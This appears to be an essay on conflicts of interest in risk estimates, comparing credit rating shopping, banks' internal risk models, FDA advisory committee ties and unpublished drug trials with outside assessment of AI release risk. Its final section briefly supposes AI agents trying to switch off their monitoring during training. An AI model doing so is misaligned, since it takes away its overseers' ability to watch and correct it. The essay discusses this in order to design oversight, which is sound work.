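In a model the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed in 2009, each rating agency makes an honest forecast of an asset's value, which is unbiased but contains some error. The issuer looks at the forecasts and publishes only the most favourable, a practice called rating shopping. Investors see that forecast and do not allow for the unpublished ones.

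For a simple asset, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by shopping for a rating. As assets become harder to judge, the agencies' forecasts differ more and the most favourable one is further from the truth. This could explain why the issuer-pays model seemed to work for decades. Issuers had an incentive to shop from the 1970s, but it had little effect until they began selling very complicated securities.

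The same effect is easy to calculate for an AI model. Suppose the true risk from a release is 1% and the developer's risk limit is 0.1%. Five assessors each estimate the risk honestly. Their errors are normally distributed in the logarithm of the risk, so an estimate is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high by that factor. The developer publishes only the lowest estimate.

If the typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of two, about two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.5% and 2%. The lowest of five is typically about 0.45%, which is less than half the true risk but still well over the limit. If the typical error is a factor of ten, about two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.1% and 10%, and the lowest of five is typically about 0.07%, so the model passes even though every assessor was honest.

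With errors that large, a single assessor would estimate the risk at below 0.1% about 16% of the time, while the lowest of five estimates would be below 0.1% about 58% of the time. If the developer had to publish all five and use the median, the model would pass only about 3% of the time. Asking more assessors makes selective publication worse, since the lowest of ten estimates is typically about 0.03%.

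A reader could correct for the selection by multiplying the published figure by about 15, but only if she knew that the developer had asked five people and how large their errors usually were. The three estimates in the earlier example ranged from 0.02% to 2%, so AI risk may be closer to the factor-of-ten case.

The calculation assumes that the five assessors make independent mistakes, but they may all rely on the same tests and documents from the developer. If half the variance in their errors comes from these shared sources, the lowest of the five estimates rises to about 0.15% and the model usually fails. Shared errors leave the developer less to gain by shopping for a low estimate, but all five estimates may then be wrong in the same direction.

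*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* tested the theory on corporate bonds by estimating how favourably each agency tended to view a given firm. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that already viewed the issuer favourably, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers often delayed the less favourable ratings until after selling the bond. As the theory predicts, the effects were strongest for complex bonds, and bonds with flattering ratings were more likely to default.

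Investors recognized some of the bias and demanded higher yields on those bonds, which protected them and took away some of what the issuer gained by shopping for ratings. The people an AI catastrophe would harm have no similar way to penalize a developer for a suspiciously low estimate.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, added agencies that can understate risk to attract business. In their model, issuers can choose to buy only the most favorable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. A second agency gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. An earlier version of the paper found that, with the agencies' reporting policy held fixed, two competing agencies served investors less well than one. That version also found that agencies are more likely to understate risk in booms than in recessions.

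As a remedy, they proposed that issuers pay before learning the rating and that every rating an agency produces be disclosed. OpenAI's rule against tying an assessor's payment to the result serves the same purpose as the first measure, but no major AI developer has promised to disclose every estimate it receives.

### What happened when the payer changed

S&P's switch in 1974 is unusually good evidence because Moody's had already made the same change and continued to rate many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark for S&P's. Any general improvement in companies' finances should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it could not explain a change in the gap between them.

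Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher grades than S&P. After S&P started charging issuers in July 1974, its grades rose until the gap disappeared. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. That rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that would probably bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

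However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looked at the same switches and found that the ratings of agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. The new fees may have paid for more analysts, or issuers may have shared more information with agencies they hired. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh, and the rise in its ratings may have been partly a correction.

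Both findings can be right, because an agency might learn more from its clients and also become more lenient toward those that pay most. Better information does not obviously explain why ratings rose only for the more lucrative or more sensitive bonds, although extra work may also have been most useful on those bonds. The 2014 paper is the best evidence in this literature for letting AI developers pay assessors, since money and access can improve an estimate by more than the conflict of interest harms it.

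Later evidence is less encouraging. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and those grades matched market yields less closely and predicted default less well. Other things changed in those years too, but if the agencies had raised their grades because they knew more, their predictions should have improved.

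Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, points out that competition among rating agencies served the issuers who paid them. Issuers wanted higher ratings, not more accurate ones. A larger market of AI assessors could develop in the same way if developers do all the hiring. In that case, training more assessors would relieve the shortage without making their estimates more reliable.

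### Adjustments beyond the model

Griffin and Tang's study of CDOs comes closest to observing the judgment that turns evidence into a risk estimate. They had data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big agencies, including the agency's own model results for each. Those results agreed fairly well with a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang ran themselves, with a correlation of 0.82. But the share of each CDO that would have been rated AAA under the agency's model had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share that actually received AAA. The difference came from adjustments that the agency made outside its main model.

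In the 2009 draft, 84% of those adjustments enlarged the AAA portion, whereas adjustments that merely corrected for things the model missed would have gone in both directions. The average increase over all deals was 12.1 percentage points, and weak deals got the largest increases. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA portions under the model, the model put that portion at 42.6% of the deal, and the agency added another 26.8 points. For the fifth with the largest AAA portions under the model, the agency added almost nothing.

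Griffin and Tang looked for an innocent explanation for the adjustments, but insurance, extra collateral and the managers' experience could not account for them. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, a result that remained in the version published in 2012. If analysts had raised the grades because they noticed real strengths in the deals, those deals would have performed well.

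The agency also did not follow its own stated default standard for AAA. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met it, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own rules and made no adjustments, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

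The researchers could not observe why the analysts made these choices. According to the draft, an official examination of more than two million emails at the agencies found only a few embarrassing ones. In one, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but joked that the firm would rate a deal even if cows had put it together. The shortage of incriminating emails is more consistent with analysts sincerely believing judgments that their incentives had biased than with a deliberate plot.

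AI developers have similar discretion when they use "holistic judgment". If their staff reason as these analysts did, we would expect them to reinterpret test results most generously when a model narrowly misses a threshold, and hardly at all when it passes easily.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, another paper on CDOs, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with one rating. If issuers had simply hidden bad ratings, the tranches with one rating should have done worst, because the other agency would have rated some of them lower. The two agencies' assumptions differed considerably, yet they usually approved AAA tranches of the same size. Each made upward adjustments when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

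This behaviour, called catering, would defeat a rule that developers must publish every estimate. Suppose one assessor would honestly say 2%, but she knows that a rival has said 0.08% and that the developer will choose between them for next year's work. She revisits her assumptions and reports 0.09%. The developer publishes both figures, and readers are reassured that they agree. The public board described earlier would make this harder by having assessors submit their estimates separately.

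### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks show what happens when the interested party makes the estimate itself, as AI developers do. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses first. Riskier loans require more capital. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, let banks that met certain conditions calculate the requirement from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default.

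A small change in that estimate can free up money for a bank to lend. For a typical corporate loan, lowering the estimated chance of default from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the share of the loan that counts as risky from 90% to 75%. If the rules require capital of 8% of that share, a $100 million loan needs $7.2 million of capital at the higher estimate and $6 million at the lower one, which leaves the bank $1.2 million to lend to someone else.

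Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared several banks' estimates of the chance of default on the same loan at the same time. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks, and American regulators collect each bank's estimate for these shared loans. The study covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. A borrower's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the estimates should have differed only by random error.

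Banks' risk estimates for the same loans differed systematically. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, while another's averaged 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Over whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point.

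Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations for this pattern. The same bank reported lower risk when its own capital was thinner, so the pattern is unlikely to arise only because banks with little capital are bolder. It was at least as strong among lead banks, which have other reasons to take part in a loan, so it doesn't seem to come from banks joining only loans they feel good about. Poor skill would make estimates inaccurate, but not consistently low. The pattern was also stronger for large and risky loans, where a lower estimate reduced required capital more, and for private companies, which outsiders knew less about.

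Low-capital banks' reported risk estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged. Their loan officers apparently set rates using information about risk that was not reflected in the estimates sent to regulators. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reports the same pattern.

These comparisons show which banks were more optimistic than their peers, but not whose estimates were accurate. Germany introduced model-based capital rules in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, could compare loans under the new and old rules. The default rates that banks estimated for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans under the new rules defaulted more often, although banks had to hold much less capital against them.

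*The limits of model-based regulation* also reports that the banks charged higher interest rates on those loans, so they seem to have known that the borrowers were riskier than their models implied. In a 2021 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it. They have argued for simpler, more transparent rules.

This evidence weakens one argument for letting developers control risk estimates, which is that they will estimate carefully because a disaster would hurt them too. The banks kept the loans and lost money when borrowers defaulted, but their official estimates were still too low. Bearing the losses gave them a reason to find out the risk for themselves but no reason to report what they found.

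### Could reputation hold estimates in place?

The usual defence of having issuers pay for ratings is that no single fee is worth a rating agency's risk of losing investors' trust, according to *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, adds that well-understood ratings save funds and insurers from assessing every bond themselves, and help savers monitor those funds. It says the market consistently produces useful signals despite the potential conflict of interest.

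Reputation probably restrains raters when their errors are exposed quickly. Suppose an agency earns $1 million for a favourable rating and nothing for an unfavourable one, and an exposed error would cost it $50 million in future business. Inflating a rating loses money on average whenever the chance of exposure is above 2%. A badly misrated company might have a 10% chance of defaulting within a few years, so the agency would expect to lose money by inflating its rating. If an AI assessor faced the same fee and penalty, but only a catastrophe could expose the error, the assessor would profit on average by passing a model with a true catastrophe risk of 1%.

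Grading thousands of bonds also helps keep a rating agency honest, because any bias will show up in the bonds' default rates even if no single default proves much. An assessor who judges six AI models a year would not build up a comparable record in her lifetime.

Customers may reward agencies for higher ratings. When Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their municipal ratings, clients got higher ratings and lower borrowing costs. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* found that the two agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share. The higher ratings may well have been fairer, because cities and countries had long received harsher ratings than other borrowers. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reported that, over 30 years of Moody's data, none of the governments rated A defaulted, compared with 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages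 and other loans. The 2008 crisis accounts for part of the last figure.

A Review of Finance article summarising research across types of debt reports that rating agencies rated each type most optimistically when it brought in the most revenue. In 2005 the agencies earned about two and a half times as much from structured securities, such as CDOs, as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds. Misunderstanding complicated securities would not by itself explain why the agencies' errors tracked their income.

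S&P and Moody's eventually settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities from the crisis years, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes, but investors had already lost money.

Changing who pays for ratings would not necessarily remove the bias, because the people who use ratings can also want high ones. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades can let investors earn those yields while avoiding the capital requirements that come with a low rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping inflates ratings but argues that ending payment by issuers would not be enough to make them accurate.

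### How far the comparison holds for AI

| | Bond ratings | Banks' own estimates | AI release estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The issuer picks the agency | The bank builds the model, with a regulator's approval | The developer |
| Gain from a low estimate | Cheaper borrowing | Less capital required | Earlier or wider release |
| Use of the estimate | Grades written into many rules and contracts | A published formula | Mostly a judgment in words |
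| Evidence of errors | Defaults every year | Defaults every year | No catastrophe so far |

The comparison with banks is strongest for AI estimates that depend on judgment. Banks with little capital biased their estimates of whether a borrower would default, but not their estimates of how much they would lose if the borrower did. Plosser and Santos suggest this is because banks have more freedom to choose the data for the default estimate. A developer judging whether a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned has even more freedom, and no regulator has to approve its method first.

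Choosing who assesses a risk can bias the estimate even when the developer doesn't pay the assessor. METR accepts no fee from Anthropic, but the mechanism Skreta and Veldkamp describe can operate whenever a developer consults several people and reveals only what one of them said. An unpaid assessor may also cater to the developer in the hope of being invited back.

Credit ratings and bank risk models are a weaker guide to the size of the bias in AI, so the figures of 20% of a rating category in the S&P study and 25% at the most optimistic bank don't carry over. A bank saves a predictable amount of capital with every small reduction in its risk estimate. A developer gains nothing by lowering the estimate for a model already far below its risk limit, so that estimate may not be biased at all. Developers may also consult so few outsiders that they have few estimates to choose from. And AI companies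 employ people who joined because they worry about catastrophe and who might warn the public, which rating agencies did not have to fear from their own staff.

Better data would settle much of this. A register of every outside estimate a developer requests, with the date and the question asked, would show whether unpublished estimates are higher than published ones. Researchers could also check whether a company's estimates fall when a rival has just launched a better model or when the company is about to raise money, as banks' estimates fell when capital was short. If they do, the evidence alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. Researchers could also compare a company's risk report with its actions, as economists compared banks' estimates with the interest rates those banks charged. A developer that calls a model safe but forbids its own staff to run it without supervision may privately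 hold a higher estimate than the one it reports.

The most direct test would have two assessors with the same access estimate each model's risk, one chosen by the developer and one chosen at random. If two such estimates typically differ by a factor of ten, it would take nearly 90 models to show with reasonable confidence that the developer's assessors give estimates half as high as the others. It would take about ten models to detect a tenfold bias. Progress would be faster if the assessors also forecast outcomes that will be known within months, such as whether attackers will get around a particular safeguard within 90 days of release.

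Comparing estimates can distort them. Plosser and Santos warn that if regulators formally compare banks' estimates, each bank may report what it expects the others to say instead of what it believes. AI assessors would be tempted to do the same if they knew that researchers would rank them by how far their estimates were from the average, so the researchers would need to score the estimates against what later happened.

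## Do experts' financial ties change their verdicts? Evidence from drug advisory committees

Credit ratings and bank models show how a company with a stake in an estimate can bias it. Individual scientists might be less biased, since they may consult for several firms and their careers depend on their judgment. AI developers need such experts, but many of the people who know most about dangerous pathogens or large training runs have worked for a developer, advised one or taken its money. There is a case for excluding them if those ties distort their verdicts, but otherwise excluding them would waste scarce knowledge.

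Leading specialists often consult for the companies whose drugs they study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks some of these specialists to sit on advisory committees and vote in public on whether a drug is safe and effective. Transcripts record how committee members voted and which ties they declared, so researchers can compare the two.

### How an advisory committee works

A company that wants to sell a new drug runs the trials and gives the data to the FDA, whose staff do their own analysis. In a difficult case, the agency may convene an advisory committee made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists. The committee hears from the company, FDA staff and members of the public, then votes, for example on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Lurie and colleagues (2006) report in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* that 21% of new-drug approvals in 2001 followed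 such a meeting.

The FDA doesn't have to follow a committee's vote, but it usually does. It disagreed with its committees 16% of the time between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

The company therefore supplies the evidence, while the agency picks the panel and makes the decision. An AI developer may do all three. Experts a developer picks may be more biased than those the FDA has screened.

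That screening covers both financial interests that the law restricts and ties that could make a member appear biased, according to Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues (2017) in *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior*. A member with a serious conflict may have to sit out the meeting, which is called recusal, or the FDA may grant a waiver that lets her take part. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* gives the agency's two grounds for a waiver: the interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity, and the need for her services outweighs the conflict.

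### The painkiller vote of 2005

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 over a link to heart attacks and strokes, after millions of people had taken it (Michigan Public, 2018). In February 2005 the FDA asked a 32-member panel whether Vioxx could return and whether two similar Pfizer drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, should stay on sale. The panel favoured allowing the sale of all three. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* then cited a New York Times report that ten members had recently consulted for companies that made such drugs.

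The table gives votes for and against each drug. The Celebrex row is derived from the totals in California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*.

| Drug | Ten advisers with ties | Other advisers | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 10–0 | 21–1 | 31–1 |
| Bextra | 9–1 | 8–12 | 17–13 |
| Vioxx | 9–1 | 8–14 | 17–15 |

Without the votes of the ten members with financial ties, the panel would have rejected both Bextra and Vioxx. Members with and without ties agreed about Celebrex, for which the evidence was most reassuring, but disagreed about Bextra and Vioxx, which troubled those without ties. The rating agency in Griffin and Tang's study was also most generous to the weakest securities.

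But this was one panel, and companies don't hire consultants at random. They may have chosen these ten because they already favored such drugs, in which case the fees didn't change their minds. The vote also had less effect than the margins suggest. Vioxx never returned to the market, and Pfizer withdrew Bextra within months at the FDA's request, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA panel turns down Merck pill* (2007). The agency could overrule its panel because it had its own staff and its own copy of the data.

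### What larger studies found

Lurie, then at the consumer group Public Citizen, and his colleagues read the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a conflict. The FDA recused members in only 1% of cases.

To see whether ties affected votes, Lurie and colleagues compared members of the same meeting, who had all heard the same evidence about the same drug. They could not make this comparison where the vote was unanimous or nobody had a conflict, which left 23 meetings. At these, members with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. For example, if 60% of members without ties supported a drug, about 66% of those with ties would. Excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed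 the result at any meeting.

The link appeared for members with ties to a competitor of the company under review, who had no obvious reason to help the company. Members with ties to the company itself seemed, if anything, less favourable, but this result rests on only 11 meetings and is compatible with a substantial bias either way. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst conflicts with the company itself, or that any industry tie may indicate a friendlier attitude to industry.

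The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that defenders of the FDA took the study as proof that its rules worked. The rules may have worked, but the study included so few close votes that it could easily have missed the rare meeting where financial ties decided the outcome. The painkiller vote was just outside the study's period.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. She separated members whose only ties were to the company under review from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds of voting for the company were 1.49 times as high for members with exclusive ties as for members with none. For members who had served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were almost five times as high. If half of the members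 without ties supported a drug, these figures would imply support from about 60% of those with exclusive ties and 83% of those from the company's advisory boards.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. But their odds ratio of 1.16 was not far from the 1.49 for members tied only to the company, and chance could account for much of the gap. If the difference is real, it may be because a specialist who advises five firms has less to lose by annoying one of them, and helping one may hurt another. The evidence about advisory boards is stronger, but a company may invite people to its board because they already like its products.

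Pham-Kanter and Lurie disagree about which ties matter, and later work has not settled the question. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviews 18 studies and finds mixed evidence that members' ties affect their votes.

They found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who testify. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of praising the drug compared with speakers without them. Companies pay for some of these speakers to attend, and can choose patients whom the drug has helped. Those patients may be truthful, but the committee does not hear from patients whose travel nobody paid for. AI developers could similarly give early access to customers likely to report that a model is useful and harmless.

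### Money that arrives after the vote

A committee member can declare only the financial ties she has when she votes. *Hidden conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an investigation for the journal *Science*, examined what 107 doctors received from drug companies after advising the FDA on 28 drugs it approved between 2008 and 2014. Most later received money or research support from the makers of those drugs or from their competitors. Forty received more than $10,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

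These payments do not prove that anyone sold a vote. Drug companies pay many prominent doctors, and Piller had no comparison group of similar specialists who had never advised the FDA. Some of the money paid for research, and a company with a newly approved drug has good reason to hire experts on the disease. But advisers could not have disclosed these payments before they voted, and an adviser may vote with future work in mind. Cooling-off periods for AI assessors address this only if they also cover consulting and grants.

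### The cost of excluding experts

In 2007, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which required the agency to reduce its rate of waivers in steps, to three-quarters of the 2007 level by 2012. In 2008, the FDA said it would generally exclude anyone with more than $50,000 at stake. Several studies in the review by Gentilini and colleagues suggest that conflicts among members became less common after these changes. Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012 after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill its panels.

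Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can deprive a committee of the expertise it most needs. In 2005, the FDA convened a panel on muraglitazar, a diabetes drug suspected of harming the heart, but no cardiologist took part. According to Lurie and colleagues, this was partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. The panel backed the drug. Weeks later, outside cardiologists reanalysed the trial data and found that patients taking the drug had roughly twice the rate of deaths and serious cardiovascular events. The company eventually abandoned the drug.

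Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the 2007 law and that members became more likely to vote for approval. If financial ties made members lenient, excluding people with ties should have led to more votes against approval. Cooper and Riskind also found that members with more industry ties, on a broader measure than the FDA's, were less likely to support a drug. This may be because experts who have worked on many trials know better where to look for faults. The additional votes for approval were not necessarily mistakes, since companies may have brought better drugs to the committees after 2007.

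Whether to exclude an expert with financial ties depends partly on how many other experts are available. Suppose experts with ties underestimate a risk by a factor of two on average, with a typical random error of a factor of three. Experts without ties have no bias but know less, so their typical error is a factor of ten. A single expert with ties will usually be closer to the truth, with an overall error of about a factor of 3.7. Averaging the estimates of nine independent experts on a logarithmic scale reduces the random errors but not the shared bias, and the two groups then do about equally well, each with an error of roughly a factor of 2.2. With more than nine experts in each group, the group without ties does better.

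A field with few qualified assessors may therefore lose accuracy if it excludes everyone with a financial tie. It could instead let those experts explain the evidence and answer questions while others make the estimate. For example, the FDA could have heard from the conflicted cardiologist without giving him a vote.

### Fewer meetings and new members

The FDA has recently relied less on its committees. It held seven advisory meetings on drugs in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, and went against the advice from three of the seven, according to BioSpace. In September 2025 the official then in charge of drug reviews said he didn't think meetings on individual drugs were needed. The agency went nine months without one. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that a panel voted 6–3 against one cancer drug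 and 7–1 for another in April 2026.

Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* reports that shortly before that meeting a senior FDA official complained that panels were slow and costly, that some members did not read their papers, and that the agency had granted many waivers for conflicts. Expertise was also missing for reasons other than conflict rules. An insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting specialists for a meeting in May 2025. By 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) was advertising nationally for members to fill vacancies in fields from oncology to medical devices.

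The FDA changed the makeup of an advisory panel during a dispute over peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness clinics sell as injections. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. uses peptides and wants looser restrictions. Earlier panels, mostly academics, had repeatedly voted against letting pharmacies prepare such drugs to order. For a July 2026 meeting, the FDA named a panel on which at least seven members had ties to peptide businesses or clinics, according to HealthDay's *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (2026). A government spokesperson said that everyone had passed the usual ethics review.

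The FDA's scientists opposed all seven peptides under review because the evidence was too thin. *The future of peptides in the US is about to become clearer* (Howard, 2026) reports that the panel supported six of them, each by a margin of three votes or fewer. Lurie, now a former FDA official, told AFP that he was seeing "the demise of the advisory committee as a useful instrument" (Gulf News, *US panel backs trendy peptides despite safety concerns*). Members who voted yes cited medical freedom among their reasons, so their beliefs may have mattered more than their income. The officials who chose the members would have had the same influence whichever mattered more.

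Kennedy had earlier cited conflicts of interest as a reason to remove experts. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, calling it a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". A federal judge blocked most of his replacements in March 2026 and suspended their votes. The judge wrote that only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He also found that the committee probably broke a law requiring advisory panels to be fairly balanced (Your Local Epidemiologist, *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*).

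The case was still open that October, when appeal judges questioned the order and one said he could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Meanwhile, no committee could vote. A new flu vaccine won FDA approval in August without the recommendation that would require most private insurers to cover it, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

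A general charge of serving industry is easy to make against almost any expert. A rule with a fixed threshold, such as $50,000 or any advisory role in the past two years, is harder to use selectively because it also applies to the experts who would replace those it excludes.

### Does disclosure protect the listener?

Disclosing financial ties seems like a compromise because the expert can stay and the audience can discount her advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance and guessed how much money it held. Others acted as advisers, examining the jar up close and sending the guessers a suggestion. All guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while the other advisers earned more when it was high.

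Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When the guessers knew about the incentive to push guesses up, the suggestions rose to about $24. The guessers discounted this advice more heavily, but not by enough, and they earned less than when the conflict was secret. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

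Advising on coin jars is very different from serving on a drug panel, where experts have colleagues and reputations. Later experiments also found more benefit from disclosure. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when listeners could penalise a misleading adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems to work better when someone can act on it.

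The FDA had less encouraging results when it began requiring members in 2002 to declare the type and value of each tie at meetings on specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that almost everyone complied, but conflicts and recusals remained about as common as before. The new rules did not require members to name the competitors that paid them, and the share of conflicts for which the audience learned the company's name fell from 54% to 1%.

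People can also discount a conflicted source too heavily. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding source. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial, even if the trial was rigorous. Similarly, a reader of an AI risk report who learns that an assessor consults for the developer still can't tell whether to accept the assessor's risk estimate of 0.08%, double it or ignore it.

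### Trials that nobody publishes

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still reach the wrong answer if the company chooses which evidence it sees. The clearest measurement of this kind of selection comes from antidepressants. Companies have to tell the FDA about the trials they run to support an application, including those that fail, but for years they could decide which to publish in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and his colleagues, compared the agency's files with what appeared in journals.

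The FDA had records of 74 trials of 12 drugs, and its reviewers judged 38 of them positive. All but one of those 38 appeared in journals. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the result look positive, so only three appeared as failed or doubtful. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the published trials than in the full set.

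The main remedy is registration, in which researchers enter a trial in a public database before it starts and state how many patients they will recruit and which outcome will count as success. Anyone can then see when a result is missing or the definition of success has changed. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and the 2007 law that limited waivers also required many trials to report results publicly.

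Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration became standard, only two of 25 did. Researchers may have been testing less promising treatments by then, but such a large fall suggests that earlier teams had some freedom to pick the outcome that looked best. Registration also needs enforcement, since Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of trials covered by the American reporting rule had posted results on time.

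An AI developer could gain even more by choosing which test results to publish, because it can repeat a test in an afternoon. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a noisy safety test. If the developer tries five versions of the test and publishes only one that the model passes, the model has an 83% chance of looking safe.

A register could require the developer to state the model version, the test and the passing score before running a test for a release decision, and then to report every attempt. Staff often need to change a test when a model does something unexpected. Trial registries allow for such changes by keeping the original entry and dating each amendment, so researchers can adapt, but others can see if they moved the passing score after seeing the results.

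### Monitors whom the company pays

Drug trials also have monitors who resemble embedded assessors. In many large trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the drug, so that their hopes can't affect the results. The company usually doesn't know either. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, therefore sees the results while the trial is running and checks that the drug is not killing people.

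The company normally appoints and pays the members. Before they see any results, they agree on a charter that sets when they will meet, what they will examine and what size of difference would justify stopping the trial. They can recommend that the company continue, change or end it. The company makes the final decision, but if it ignored a warning about deaths, it would have to explain itself to regulators, hospital ethics boards and perhaps a court.

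These committees have ended some very valuable projects. In December 2006, the committee for Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib reported that, in a trial of about 15,000 people, 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of the others. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug and stopped its development almost immediately. The trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal also stopped early on the advice of its outside monitors.

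Payment by the company doesn't always make experts lenient. The torcetrapib monitors had a narrow question, a threshold they had set in advance, and data that Pfizer's executives had not seen and could not reinterpret. Pfizer would also have faced enormous lawsuits if it had carried on. But known successes are a biased sample, because a committee that was too slow to act would attract less notice. Researchers also count monitoring work as a financial tie. It made up 7% of the conflicts in Pham-Kanter's study, according to Milbank (2016).

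### What carries over to AI

The evidence on selective publication applies most directly to AI, because it doesn't depend on how any expert thinks. Registration would help whether or not the assessors who read the results are paid.

AI developers could also use a charter, at least for behaviour that assessors can count. Before a large training run, a developer and its assessors could agree that the assessors will recommend a pause if agents try to switch off their monitoring more than a set number of times. The assessors would see the logs as they come in. Executives would find it harder to call the threshold unreasonable after agreeing to it. This works less well for the chance of a catastrophe after release, because assessors would have no count comparable to 82 deaths against 51.

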